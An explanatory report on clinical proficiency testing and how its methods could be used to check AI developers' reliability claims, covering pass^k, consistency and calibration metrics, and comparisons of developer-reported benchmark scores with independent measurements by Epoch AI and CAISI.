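# Independent proficiency testing of AI reliability claims

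## What is proficiency testing, and how does it work in clinical laboratories?

In proficiency testing, an independent body sends a laboratory samples whose values the laboratory does not know. The laboratory analyses them and reports its results, which the body then scores. Clinical laboratories, which test blood, urine and tissue for doctors, have worked under national schemes of this kind for about fifty years. Water-testing and calibration laboratories also use such schemes.

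Proficiency testing schemes exist because the person who uses a laboratory result cannot check it. A doctor who reads that a patient's potassium is high cannot tell whether the patient is ill or the analyser has drifted. Sending the same blood to a second laboratory might reveal a disagreement, but it would not show which laboratory was wrong, and no hospital could afford to do it every time. The doctor therefore has to rely on the laboratory. Buyers of AI models are in much the same position. A company may announce that its model answers 92% of a set of medical questions correctly, but a hospital considering the model can seldom check the figure.

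Proficiency testing checks a laboratory's results on a few samples whose correct answers somebody else knows, and treats the score as evidence about all its other results. The score is good evidence only to the extent that the test samples resemble ordinary ones and the laboratory handles both in the same way. Most of the rules for proficiency testing protect these similarities.

Proficiency testing (PT) is the most common form of external quality assessment (EQA), which covers any arrangement in which an outside body checks laboratory results. Ji, Parkin and colleagues (2020), in *External Quality Assessment Program for Next-Generation Sequencing-Based HIV Drug Resistance Testing*, list PT as one form of EQA, alongside on-site visits and the rechecking of samples that a laboratory has already tested. Buchta, Marrington and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the scenes of EQA*, a five-part series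 on how schemes work, report that the international federation of clinical chemists reserves "PT" for checks that serve a regulator and "EQA" for schemes with an educational purpose. Practitioners mostly ignore this distinction, and Europeans tend to write EQA while North Americans tend to write PT.

### One round, step by step

A scheme runs in rounds, usually several a year. The second part of Buchta, Marrington and colleagues' *Behind the scenes of EQA* describes a round from beginning to end.

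The scheme provider, the body that runs the scheme, first looks for samples that resemble those of patients and cover both healthy and diseased ranges. It needs enough material for every participating laboratory, and the vials must match, because if one holds more glucose than the next, two laboratories can disagree without either having made a mistake. The samples must also remain stable in the post. Providers sometimes ship samples for several rounds at once to save money, which leaves the participants responsible for storage and makes it hard to change the samples later. Being able to change them mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants of the virus kept appearing.

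The laboratory then treats the samples as if they had come from patients. Staff log them in the laboratory's computer system, and the people who normally run the test run it on these samples too. Some differences remain, such as having to reconstitute freeze-dried material first. Many laboratories also enter results for the scheme by hand, although they send patients' results electronically. A laboratory can therefore fail because of a typing error, even if its measurement was right and the error would not have affected patients. Some providers now offer a direct electronic link, partly for this reason.

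Laboratories must submit their results by a fixed date, and the provider cannot accept late answers once it has published the correct values. The provider compares each result with the assigned value, which the scheme treats as correct, and sends each laboratory a report showing how far off its result was and how large an error was allowed. The report may include expert comment on likely sources of error. A laboratory that disagrees with its score can appeal.

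The point of proficiency testing is for laboratories to act on their results. A laboratory that does badly looks for the cause and checks which patients' results since its last satisfactory round might also be wrong. Test results can also reveal problems with the instruments laboratories use. When most users of one make of analyser err in the same direction, the likely cause is the analyser, or the way the sample material behaves in it, and the provider can raise the problem with the manufacturer.

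Ji and colleagues describe a proficiency testing programme that the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases has funded for laboratories that look for drug resistance in HIV. The provider prepares panels of five specimens and first uses commercial tests to measure how much virus each contains and identify its resistance mutations. The laboratories then read the genetic sequence of the virus in each specimen. The provider compares each laboratory's sequences with the group's consensus and sends the scores to the laboratories and to the agencies that asked for them. Laboratories that the institute supports take the test twice a year.

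### Where the practice came from

The US military was surveying the competence of syphilis-testing laboratories in the 1930s. The first published surveys of blood chemistry followed in the United States in the late 1940s and in Britain in the early 1950s. Buchta and colleagues recount that laboratories testing the same sample in these surveys reported values that differed by a factor of two to four. The choice of method did not explain the spread, which appeared even when the sample was a solution of the pure substance in water. In almost all cases, the surveys found no sign of bias.

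During the 1950s and 1960s, laboratories borrowed internal quality control from manufacturing. They ran control material alongside patients' samples and held back results if the control came out wrong. This shows whether a laboratory's process is stable, but not whether its results agree with those of other laboratories, so a laboratory that relies on internal control alone can be consistently wrong for years without knowing it. National and regional schemes to check agreement between laboratories began in the United States, Britain and other countries in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and by the mid-1980s many countries had one.

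Some governments made participation compulsory and others left it to the profession. Buchta and colleagues tabulated the rules in 34 countries, 21 of which require participation by law without qualification. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden do not.

### The American handling rules

The United States has some of the most explicit rules on proficiency testing. They implement the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*. A laboratory that performs anything beyond the simplest tests must enrol in an approved scheme and handle the scheme's samples as it handles patients' specimens. The regulation spells out what that means, and each provision blocks a particular way for a laboratory to look better than it is.

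The laboratory tests the samples along with its regular patient workload, using the staff and method it routinely uses for that test. It may not save them for its best technician or a less busy time. The person who did the test and the laboratory's director both sign a statement that they followed this rule.

The laboratory must test each proficiency sample the same number of times as it would test a patient's. The average of four readings has half the random error of one reading, so a laboratory that averaged four readings of each proficiency sample but took only one per patient would earn a score that overstated the accuracy of its patients' results.

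Laboratories, including separate sites of the same organisation, may not discuss the samples with each other until the reporting deadline has passed. They also may not send test samples to another laboratory, and can lose their certificates if they do. This second ban conflicts with the requirement to treat test samples like patients' specimens, because many laboratories routinely send certain specimens elsewhere for confirmatory testing. Under the regulation, a laboratory must stop at the point where it would have referred the specimen. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) warns that large hospital networks are especially at risk of breaking these rules, because their laboratories share staff and computer systems and think of themselves as one laboratory even though they are legally separate.

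The test is still not blind because the laboratory knows which vials came from the scheme. The regulation relies on signatures and on records, which the laboratory must keep for two years.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the provider to make its samples mimic patient specimens where possible, have a scientifically defensible way of determining the correct result, and report scores within 60 days of the deadline. For bacteriology, its *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* set a minimum of five samples per round and three rounds a year. The pass mark is 80% for bacteriology and most other kinds of test, but 100% for blood grouping, because one wrong blood group can kill. A laboratory that fails two consecutive rounds, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful".

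With so few samples, proficiency testing catches gross and persistent failure but is poor at telling a good laboratory from a mediocre one, at least within a single year. Suppose that every sample is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that a laboratory passes a round if it gets at least four of five samples right. A laboratory that is right 90% of the time passes a given round about 92% of the time. One that is right only 70% of the time still passes 53% of the time, and has a slightly better than even chance of getting through a year of three rounds without being labelled "unsuccessful". Scheme providers accept this because every extra sample costs money to make, ship and analyse. An AI test item costs far less to send, so a scheme for AI models could use hundreds or thousands of them.

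### What counts as the right answer

A proficiency testing provider can establish the correct value in several ways. It can add a weighed amount of a pure substance to material that contains none and calculate the concentration. It can buy certified reference material or ask a specialist laboratory to apply a reference method, though reference methods are slow and expensive and do not exist for every substance. Or it can use a consensus of a few expert laboratories or all the participants, typically an average that limits the effect of outliers. Consensus is cheap and always available, but Buchta and colleagues point out that the majority can be wrong.

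A fair comparison with the assigned value depends on two further things. The first is commutability, which means that the sample behaves under measurement as a real patient's sample does. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the control materials that laboratories run themselves, which should behave as much like patient samples as possible. Processing can make a sample less commutable. If freeze-dried serum read 10% too high on one make of analyser that measured fresh blood correctly, every laboratory using that analyser would appear to be 10% out, even though its patients' results were right.

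Providers get round the problem by comparing each laboratory only with its peer group, which consists of laboratories that use similar instruments, methods or reagents. In the example, all users of the affected analyser read 10% high together, so none stands out. However, peer grouping also hides a real fault in the analyser, one that does affect patients. A good score against peers means that a laboratory uses its equipment as well as other users do. To learn whether the equipment is accurate, the provider needs a commutable sample and a value from a reference method.

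### Scoring a result

Two international standards govern the technical side. ISO/IEC 17043, last revised in 2023, sets out what makes a scheme provider competent, though it gives no guidance on how to design a programme. ISO 13528 supplies the statistics. ISO (2015), the International Organization for Standardization, defines the most familiar score in the second edition of that standard, which ISO (2022) has since replaced with a third:

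z = (reported value − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

The allowed standard deviation is the spread expected among laboratories that are all doing the job properly. A z-score expresses an error as a multiple of that spread, so results for different tests, such as sodium and cholesterol, can be compared. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning that the laboratory should check its procedure, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory and calls for corrective action. These cut-offs come from the normal distribution. If a competent laboratory's errors follow it, only about 5% of its scores will fall outside ±2 by chance, and about 0.3% outside ±3.

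If a sample has an assigned value of 100 and an allowed standard deviation of 4, a laboratory that reports 109 scores (109 − 100) / 4 = 2.25, which is a warning. A result of 108 would be satisfactory, and a result of 112 would fail.

Whether a result passes depends heavily on the denominator. With an allowed deviation of 3 instead of 4, the same 109 gives z = 3 and fails; with 5, it gives 1.8 and passes. Some schemes calculate the allowed deviation from the scatter of the participants' own results, but ISO lists drawbacks to this method. The figure varies from round to round, by some 30% either way with twenty participants. Worse, roughly the same share of laboratories will pass however good or bad they are as a group, because a poor group's results scatter more, which widens the tolerance. Setting the figure in advance, according to how accurate a result has to be for its use, avoids both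 problems.

If the assigned value is uncertain, a laboratory may fail because of the provider's error. ISO treats the uncertainty as negligible if it is below 0.3 times the allowed standard deviation, which here means below 1.2. If it is larger, the provider can square the uncertainty and the standard deviation, add them, and use the square root of the sum as the score's denominator. With an uncertainty of 3, the denominator rises from 4 to √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the score of the laboratory that reported 109 falls from 2.25, a warning, to 1.8, which is satisfactory.

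Laboratories often state how uncertain their own results are, and the less familiar zeta score tests that claim. It divides the error by the combination of the uncertainty the laboratory claims for its result and the uncertainty the provider states for the assigned value. It does not use the general tolerance. Suppose a laboratory reports 105 and claims an uncertainty of 1, and the assigned value of 100 also has an uncertainty of 1. The z-score is 1.25, so the result is good enough for use, but the zeta score is 5 / √2, or about 3.5, which indicates that the laboratory has overstated its precision.

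### Carrying the idea over to AI

AI developers publish figures for how well a model performs and, less often, say how sure they are of those figures. A reliability claim is a developer's public statement of how often, or how consistently, its model behaves correctly under stated conditions. The claims that attract the most attention are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These claims are usually based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

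A model always takes a benchmark through a harness, the software that supplies the prompts and tools, decides how many attempts the model gets, and limits time and cost. The harness corresponds roughly to a laboratory's method, and developers face the same temptation to give test items special treatment. If the harness gives the model five attempts at each task and counts the best one, the score has the flaw that the American rule against extra repeats is meant to prevent, unless customers also get five attempts and a way to pick the best.

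First-party results come from the developer, and third-party results come from someone independent of it. There are few independent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private ones, and the American CAISI and British AISI among government bodies. Demand for their work is growing, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2026 Illinois law both provide for outside evaluation. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators have worked without access to developers' live internal systems, and METR piloted the first assessment from inside a company only in March 2026.

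Proficiency testing can enter this picture in two ways, and they are easy to confuse because the model plays a different part in each.

In a proficiency test of an AI reliability claim, the developer takes the laboratory's place. The scheme provider prepares tasks that the developer has not seen, runs the model on them, and compares the result with the developer's published figure. Suppose a developer claims that its model gets 92% of tasks right, with an uncertainty of one percentage point, and the model gets 88% on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind. The sampling error on the 88% is also about one point, so the four-point gap gives a zeta score of about 2.8, which is well into the warning band. A hospital would still have to set its own tolerance to decide whether 88% is good enough, because the zeta score only checks the accuracy of the developer's claim.

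In the other, the evaluator takes the laboratory's place and the model becomes the sample. Several evaluators receive the same model, or the same recorded outputs to grade, and each reports what it measured. If one finds a success rate of 75% where the assigned value is 80% and the allowed standard deviation is 2 points, its z-score is −2.5 and it needs to check its work. ISO's definition of a participant is already broad enough to include any organisation that receives test items and submits results, and a test item may be a data set. HIV laboratories already have an equivalent in what Ji and colleagues call dry panels, which are files of sequencing data that test a laboratory's analysis without sending it blood samples.

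In both cases, the difficulty is the small number of possible participants. American law requires an approved scheme to have at least ten participants for each kind of test, and there are not many more than ten frontier developers or established evaluators in the world. For small groups, ISO advises taking the assigned value from reliable independent measurement and not using the scatter of a single round's results to set the tolerance. An AI scheme therefore could not rely on consensus among participants, as clinical schemes often do, and would need someone competent to produce reference answers. The American clinical rules offer a precedent by requiring that a "referee laboratory", which helps determine the correct answer for everyone else, has passed every round of proficiency testing for that test for at least a year.

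## What does a claim that an AI model is reliable say, and how is it measured?

A model is capable of a task if it can do the task at least once, and reliable at it if it does the task correctly every time. The usual headline figure is average accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right when it tries each of them once, which measures something between capability and reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy cannot distinguish a model that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same overall rate. Users can learn to keep those tasks away from the first model, but they have to check everything the second one does.

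### Counting successes over several tries

Let p be a model's chance of success on one item, and suppose that separate tries at the item are independent. Testers then use three statistics, each averaged over all the items:

- Average accuracy, or pass@1, is the average of p.
- Success at least once in k tries, or pass@k, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- Success in all k tries, or pass^k, is the average of p^k.

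Pass@k measures capability and pass^k measures reliability. Models with the same average accuracy can have quite different values of pass^k, as three imaginary models show:

| | Average accuracy | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A succeeds 99% of the time on every item | 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% |
| Model B always succeeds on 90% of items, and nine times in ten on the rest | 99% | almost 100% | 93.5% |
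| Model C always succeeds on 99% of items, and never on the rest | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Model A's last figure is 0.99^10, and Model B's is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^10. With an average of 99%, the rate of success in all ten tries can range from 90.4% to 99%, and it is lowest when the failures are spread evenly over the items. A benchmark that runs each item once would give all three models about the same score, even though they need different remedies. Running Model A several times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all its errors, but this would not help Model C, which lacks an ability.

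The right statistic depends on how the model is used. If a million customers each ask one question, average accuracy determines how many get a wrong answer. Pass^k matters to someone who needs the same task done correctly every night. Long jobs made up of many different steps are a separate case. The news report *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, a job that tolerates no errors fails more than half the time once it has 23 steps. For a job of ten different tasks drawn at random, Models A and B both succeed 90.4% of the time, even though Model B does better when the same task is repeated ten times.

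### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a benchmark whose main score is a version of pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary questions, some in plain text and some about a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them.

The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. Google sampled every question six times, with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), web search or code.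 Sampling more than four times gives a steadier estimate of pass^4, the chance that a model answers a question correctly on all four tries. For example, if a model gets five of six right, 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of its answers contain no error, so the estimate for that question is one third.

Kelly and colleagues found that the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and got everything right in 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on this stricter measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

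The models hardly differ when one success in several tries is enough. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, gives 99.3% to 100% for the top twelve. Kelly and colleagues report 98.5% to 100% for a different twelve, chosen to represent Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their group includes the model that scored 18.6%, which could nearly always find the right answer within a few tries but could not be relied on to find it every time.

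Astra's two figures also imply that its errors cluster in a few families. If its 2.2% of wrong answers had been spread evenly over the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 0.978^16, or 70%, of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A customer who only needs a model to read text therefore learns little from the overall score.

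These percentages do not show how often people run into errors in ordinary use. A seed question could enter the exam only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter removed the questions that all five models got right every time, which probably make up most of what people ask. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability. A representative sample of real use may turn up fewer unknown faults, but it gives stronger evidence about how the model will perform for its users. Humanity's First Exam is closer to a search for faults.

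It is also doubtful that people would pass it. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, well below Astra's.

### Rewording and consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, including Arvind Narayanan, study agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a customer database to carry out tasks. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four parts, which are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they define twelve measures across them.

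In one study, 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times. The models also did the tasks in five rewordings, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time.

The Princeton measure of consistency averages (2s − 1)² over the tasks, where s is the share of successful runs on each task. A task scores 1 if the model always completes it or always fails it, 0.36 if the model succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. An agent that never succeeds is therefore perfectly consistent on this scale, whereas Humanity's First Exam would give it zero. There is a case for the Princeton definition, since people can plan around a failure that happens every time. But a buyer who reads that a model is "95% consistent" would naturally take it to mean consistently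 right, so a developer that uses this measure has to publish accuracy beside it.

Five runs per task is also rather few. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance produces some lopsided results.

To measure robustness to rewording, the group divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. A model that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Because the ratio compares two averages, it doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. A model could fail ten tasks in the original wording and ten different ones in the new wording and still score 1. Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem by requiring success on every variant in a family. However, its variants also change objects and layout, so a failure may not be due to the wording.

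The models handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many still had trouble with paraphrases. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. They used two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that lead Humanity's First Exam, so the plateau in reliability may not have lasted.

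### Confidence and invented facts

An unreliable model would do less damage if it flagged its doubtful answers. Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

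Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a user find its errors. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where it fell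 in some of the newest models.

Developers and critics also quote hallucination rates, which measure how often a model presents statements as true without any basis. These rates depend on the denominator. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and invents answers to the other 10, its rate is 10% of all questions but about 17% of those it attempted. A model that attempts all 100, gets 70 right and invents answers to 30 answers more questions correctly but also invents three times as many answers. For long answers, testers may count individual statements instead, which gives a different rate.

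Evaluators sometimes treat calibration error as indirect evidence that a model invents facts. When Scale Labs launched its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the models on it had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Scale Labs called this strong evidence of hallucination. The models were overconfident, but a confident wrong answer can also come from a reasoning error or an outdated source, so calibration error cannot replace a count of invented facts.

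### The same questions every day

Repeating a question in a single session cannot show whether a model will give the same answer next month, after its developer has updated it or the websites it searches have changed. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started to collect evidence on this. In August 2026, it described a trial in which it asked several models about false claims circulating online, before and after it published its own fact checks (Full Fact, 2026). The answers included misinformation in both cases. The charity then began asking leading models the same questions every day, a plan it sets out in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. It defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

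The first results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover ten weeks. Staff marked by hand the models' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old information as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

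The test had only 22 questions, so its results are better evidence of which kinds of failure occur than of how common they are. The results also show that the right answer can change during a long-running test. A model that keeps quoting last year's benefit rate is consistent but wrong, so Full Fact scores timeliness separately from consistency.

### What a testable claim has to state

An outside body can test a reliability claim only if the claim is specific enough to turn out false. It needs to state the exact model version, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. It also needs to state the settings, because scores vary with the harness (the software that runs the model during the test) and with how much computation the model uses on each answer.

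The claim also has to specify the population of tasks it covers. Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model as used by specified users under specified conditions, and results from legal work support this. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) counts an answer as a pass only if it meets every marking criterion. Averaged across models, the pass rate was 44.2% for health law questions and 14.9% for family law questions, so a developer could roughly triple its score by choosing which field to test.

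The right statistic depends on the job the model does. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, wrote plans for stacking blocks and judged whether plans were valid. As a planner, it got 40 of 100 problems right at the first attempt. As a judge of a revised set of plans, it was right 61% of the time overall. It rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so its overall accuracy was a poor measure of how well it caught errors.

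The claim must state the number of tries along with the statistic, since Model A above would score 96.1% over four tries and 90.4% over ten. It also needs a margin of uncertainty, so that a tester can tell a real shortfall from bad luck.

For example, Google reported that its own flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got every question right in 80.5% of the families in Humanity's First Exam.

| Part of the claim | Gemini 4 Carbon on Humanity's First Exam |
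|---|---|
| Model version | Gemini 4 Carbon, as tested for the November 2026 report; a retest needs the same version |
| Settings | No system prompt, web search or code; a retest must also match the reasoning setting |
| Population of tasks | Elementary questions, 58% of them with pictures, from seeds that had tripped at least one earlier model |
| Statistic | Share of families with every answer right |
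| Number of tries | Four per question, estimated from six samples |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole families |

Google resamples whole families because variants of the same question tend to fail together. Treating them as 544 independent results would make the score look more certain than it is.

With 136 families, the standard error of the 80.5% is at most about 3.4 points. Suppose a scheme provider wrote 136 new families by the same rules, including the filter for questions that earlier models got wrong, and Carbon got everything right in 72% of them. That result would have a standard error of about 3.9 points. The zeta score, which divides the gap by the combined uncertainty, would be 8.5 / √(3.4² + 3.9²), or about 1.6, so the 8.5-point shortfall would not count against Google's claim. With 544 new families, the same shortfall would give a zeta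 score of 2.2, which is a warning. Adding more families could not raise the score above 2.5, because the uncertainty in Google's own figure would remain.

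## How often do developers' own figures differ from outside measurements?

When outsiders rerun a well-known public benchmark, they usually get about the same score as the developer. Broader claims, such as that a model keeps up with its best rivals or that a product never invents a source, hold up less well. Many other figures have no outside measurement for comparison.

### Rerunning a public benchmark

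Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on new models, compared its own results with figures for models from eight developers. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most non-experts get wrong. For the strongest model it had tested from each developer, it calculated a z-score by dividing the gap between the two results by the standard error of its own result. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, while Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, giving a z-score of 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. No z-score was larger than 1 in either direction, and a statistically significant difference needs about 2. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

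One of the eight, Mistral Large, tells us nothing about developers' own figures. Mistral had not published a GPQA Diamond score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. These are the other seven:

| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
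| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

Individually, these tests could detect only large exaggerations. Anthropic could have overstated Opus 4.1's score by six points and still passed. Pooling the seven models gives a more sensitive test. The calculation below uses only the numbers in the table, but it is not Epoch AI's.

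Six of the seven developers' figures are higher than the outside ones, and the average gap is 1.14 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is √(2.2² + 3.2² + 2.6² + 2.0² + 2.8² + 3.2² + 2.7²) / 7, or about 1.02. That gives a z of about 1.1 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 3.1 points. The data are therefore compatible both with no bias and with developers overstating their scores by a point or two. A bias that small would hardly matter to a hospital deciding whether a model is good enough, but it could change which of two closely matched models appears better.

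Even the pooled test is probably weaker than it needs to be. Epoch AI averages 16 runs of GPQA Diamond for most models, which should remove most of the run-to-run noise, yet the standard errors are still between 2 and 3.2 points. They seem to include chance variation in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that variation largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. Comparing their answers question by question would show more clearly whether the one-point gap is real.

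The comparison also covers just one benchmark and one model per developer, and larger gaps occur. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, and attributed the difference to test settings, which evaluators often don't report. Settings also came up in the better-known dispute over OpenAI's o3 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The Sonnet result looks like an exception for GPQA Diamond, though. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that developers' scores on it match independent runs, even though testers word the instructions differently and use different default settings.

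Developer and outside figures agree even more closely for two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated both in 2026. CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA Diamond, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the developer's figure as 90.1%. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 91.4%, with a standard error of 2 points, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* gives the developer's figure as 91.2%.

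This agreement is partly built in, because an evaluator that checks its setup against a published figure will tend to end up agreeing with that figure. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond to check that it had installed the models correctly, using the developers' recommended settings. If the score had come out five points low, CAISI would presumably have looked for a mistake of its own before doubting the developer.

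The figures agree less closely on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software faults and the harness affects the score more. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model card on Hugging Face, gives 80.6%. CAISI measured 73.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so z is about 2.5 if the developer's figure is taken as exact. But CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, harness and limits on computation. The seven-point gap is therefore weak evidence against DeepSeek.

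### Claims to match the leading models

A developer can report every score accurately and still give a misleading picture of how good its model is. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The difference came mainly from which benchmarks each side used. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between one point below and five points above Opus 4.6 on two science benchmarks and three mathematics competitions, and five points below it on SWE-bench Verified. It did far worse on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had left out:

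- It was 14 points behind on a set of hacking challenges.
- It was 16 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another.
- It was 17 points behind on a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI turns such scores into a single ranking using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that an extra 200 points means about three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999.

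These ability estimates depend on how the evaluator weights the subjects. CAISI counts its five subject areas equally, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst therefore carried about half the total weight of the nine. With more weight on mathematics, the lag would have been shorter. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it cannot have picked them after seeing DeepSeek fail, but its estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind still reflects a different mix of tests from the one behind the two-month estimate.

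DeepSeek may have chosen to report the benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have seen material like the public tests during training. Such contamination would explain a good score on old public questions and a poor one on PortBench. It explains the hacking result less well, because that benchmark uses challenges from a public website.

Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 fared similarly. The company called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points), while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. This result needs checking too, because PortBench is a single test that outsiders cannot inspect.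 It still counts against Z.ai's comparison, since a model as good as Opus 4.7 should not fall that far behind on new programming work.

### How many figures have a second source?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs these results covered.

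Most results reported by only one party may well come from outsiders, because public leaderboards test thousands of models whose developers never published a score on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that, of 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 had only third-party results, 6 had only the developer's, and 12 had both. Outsiders had therefore supplied a second figure for 12 of the 18 models with a developer's score. Outside coverage is poorer for agents, where 15.1% of results came only from the developer, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

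When several parties reported on the same model and benchmark, they often disagreed, but Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%. Both rates count differences of more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a percentage scale.

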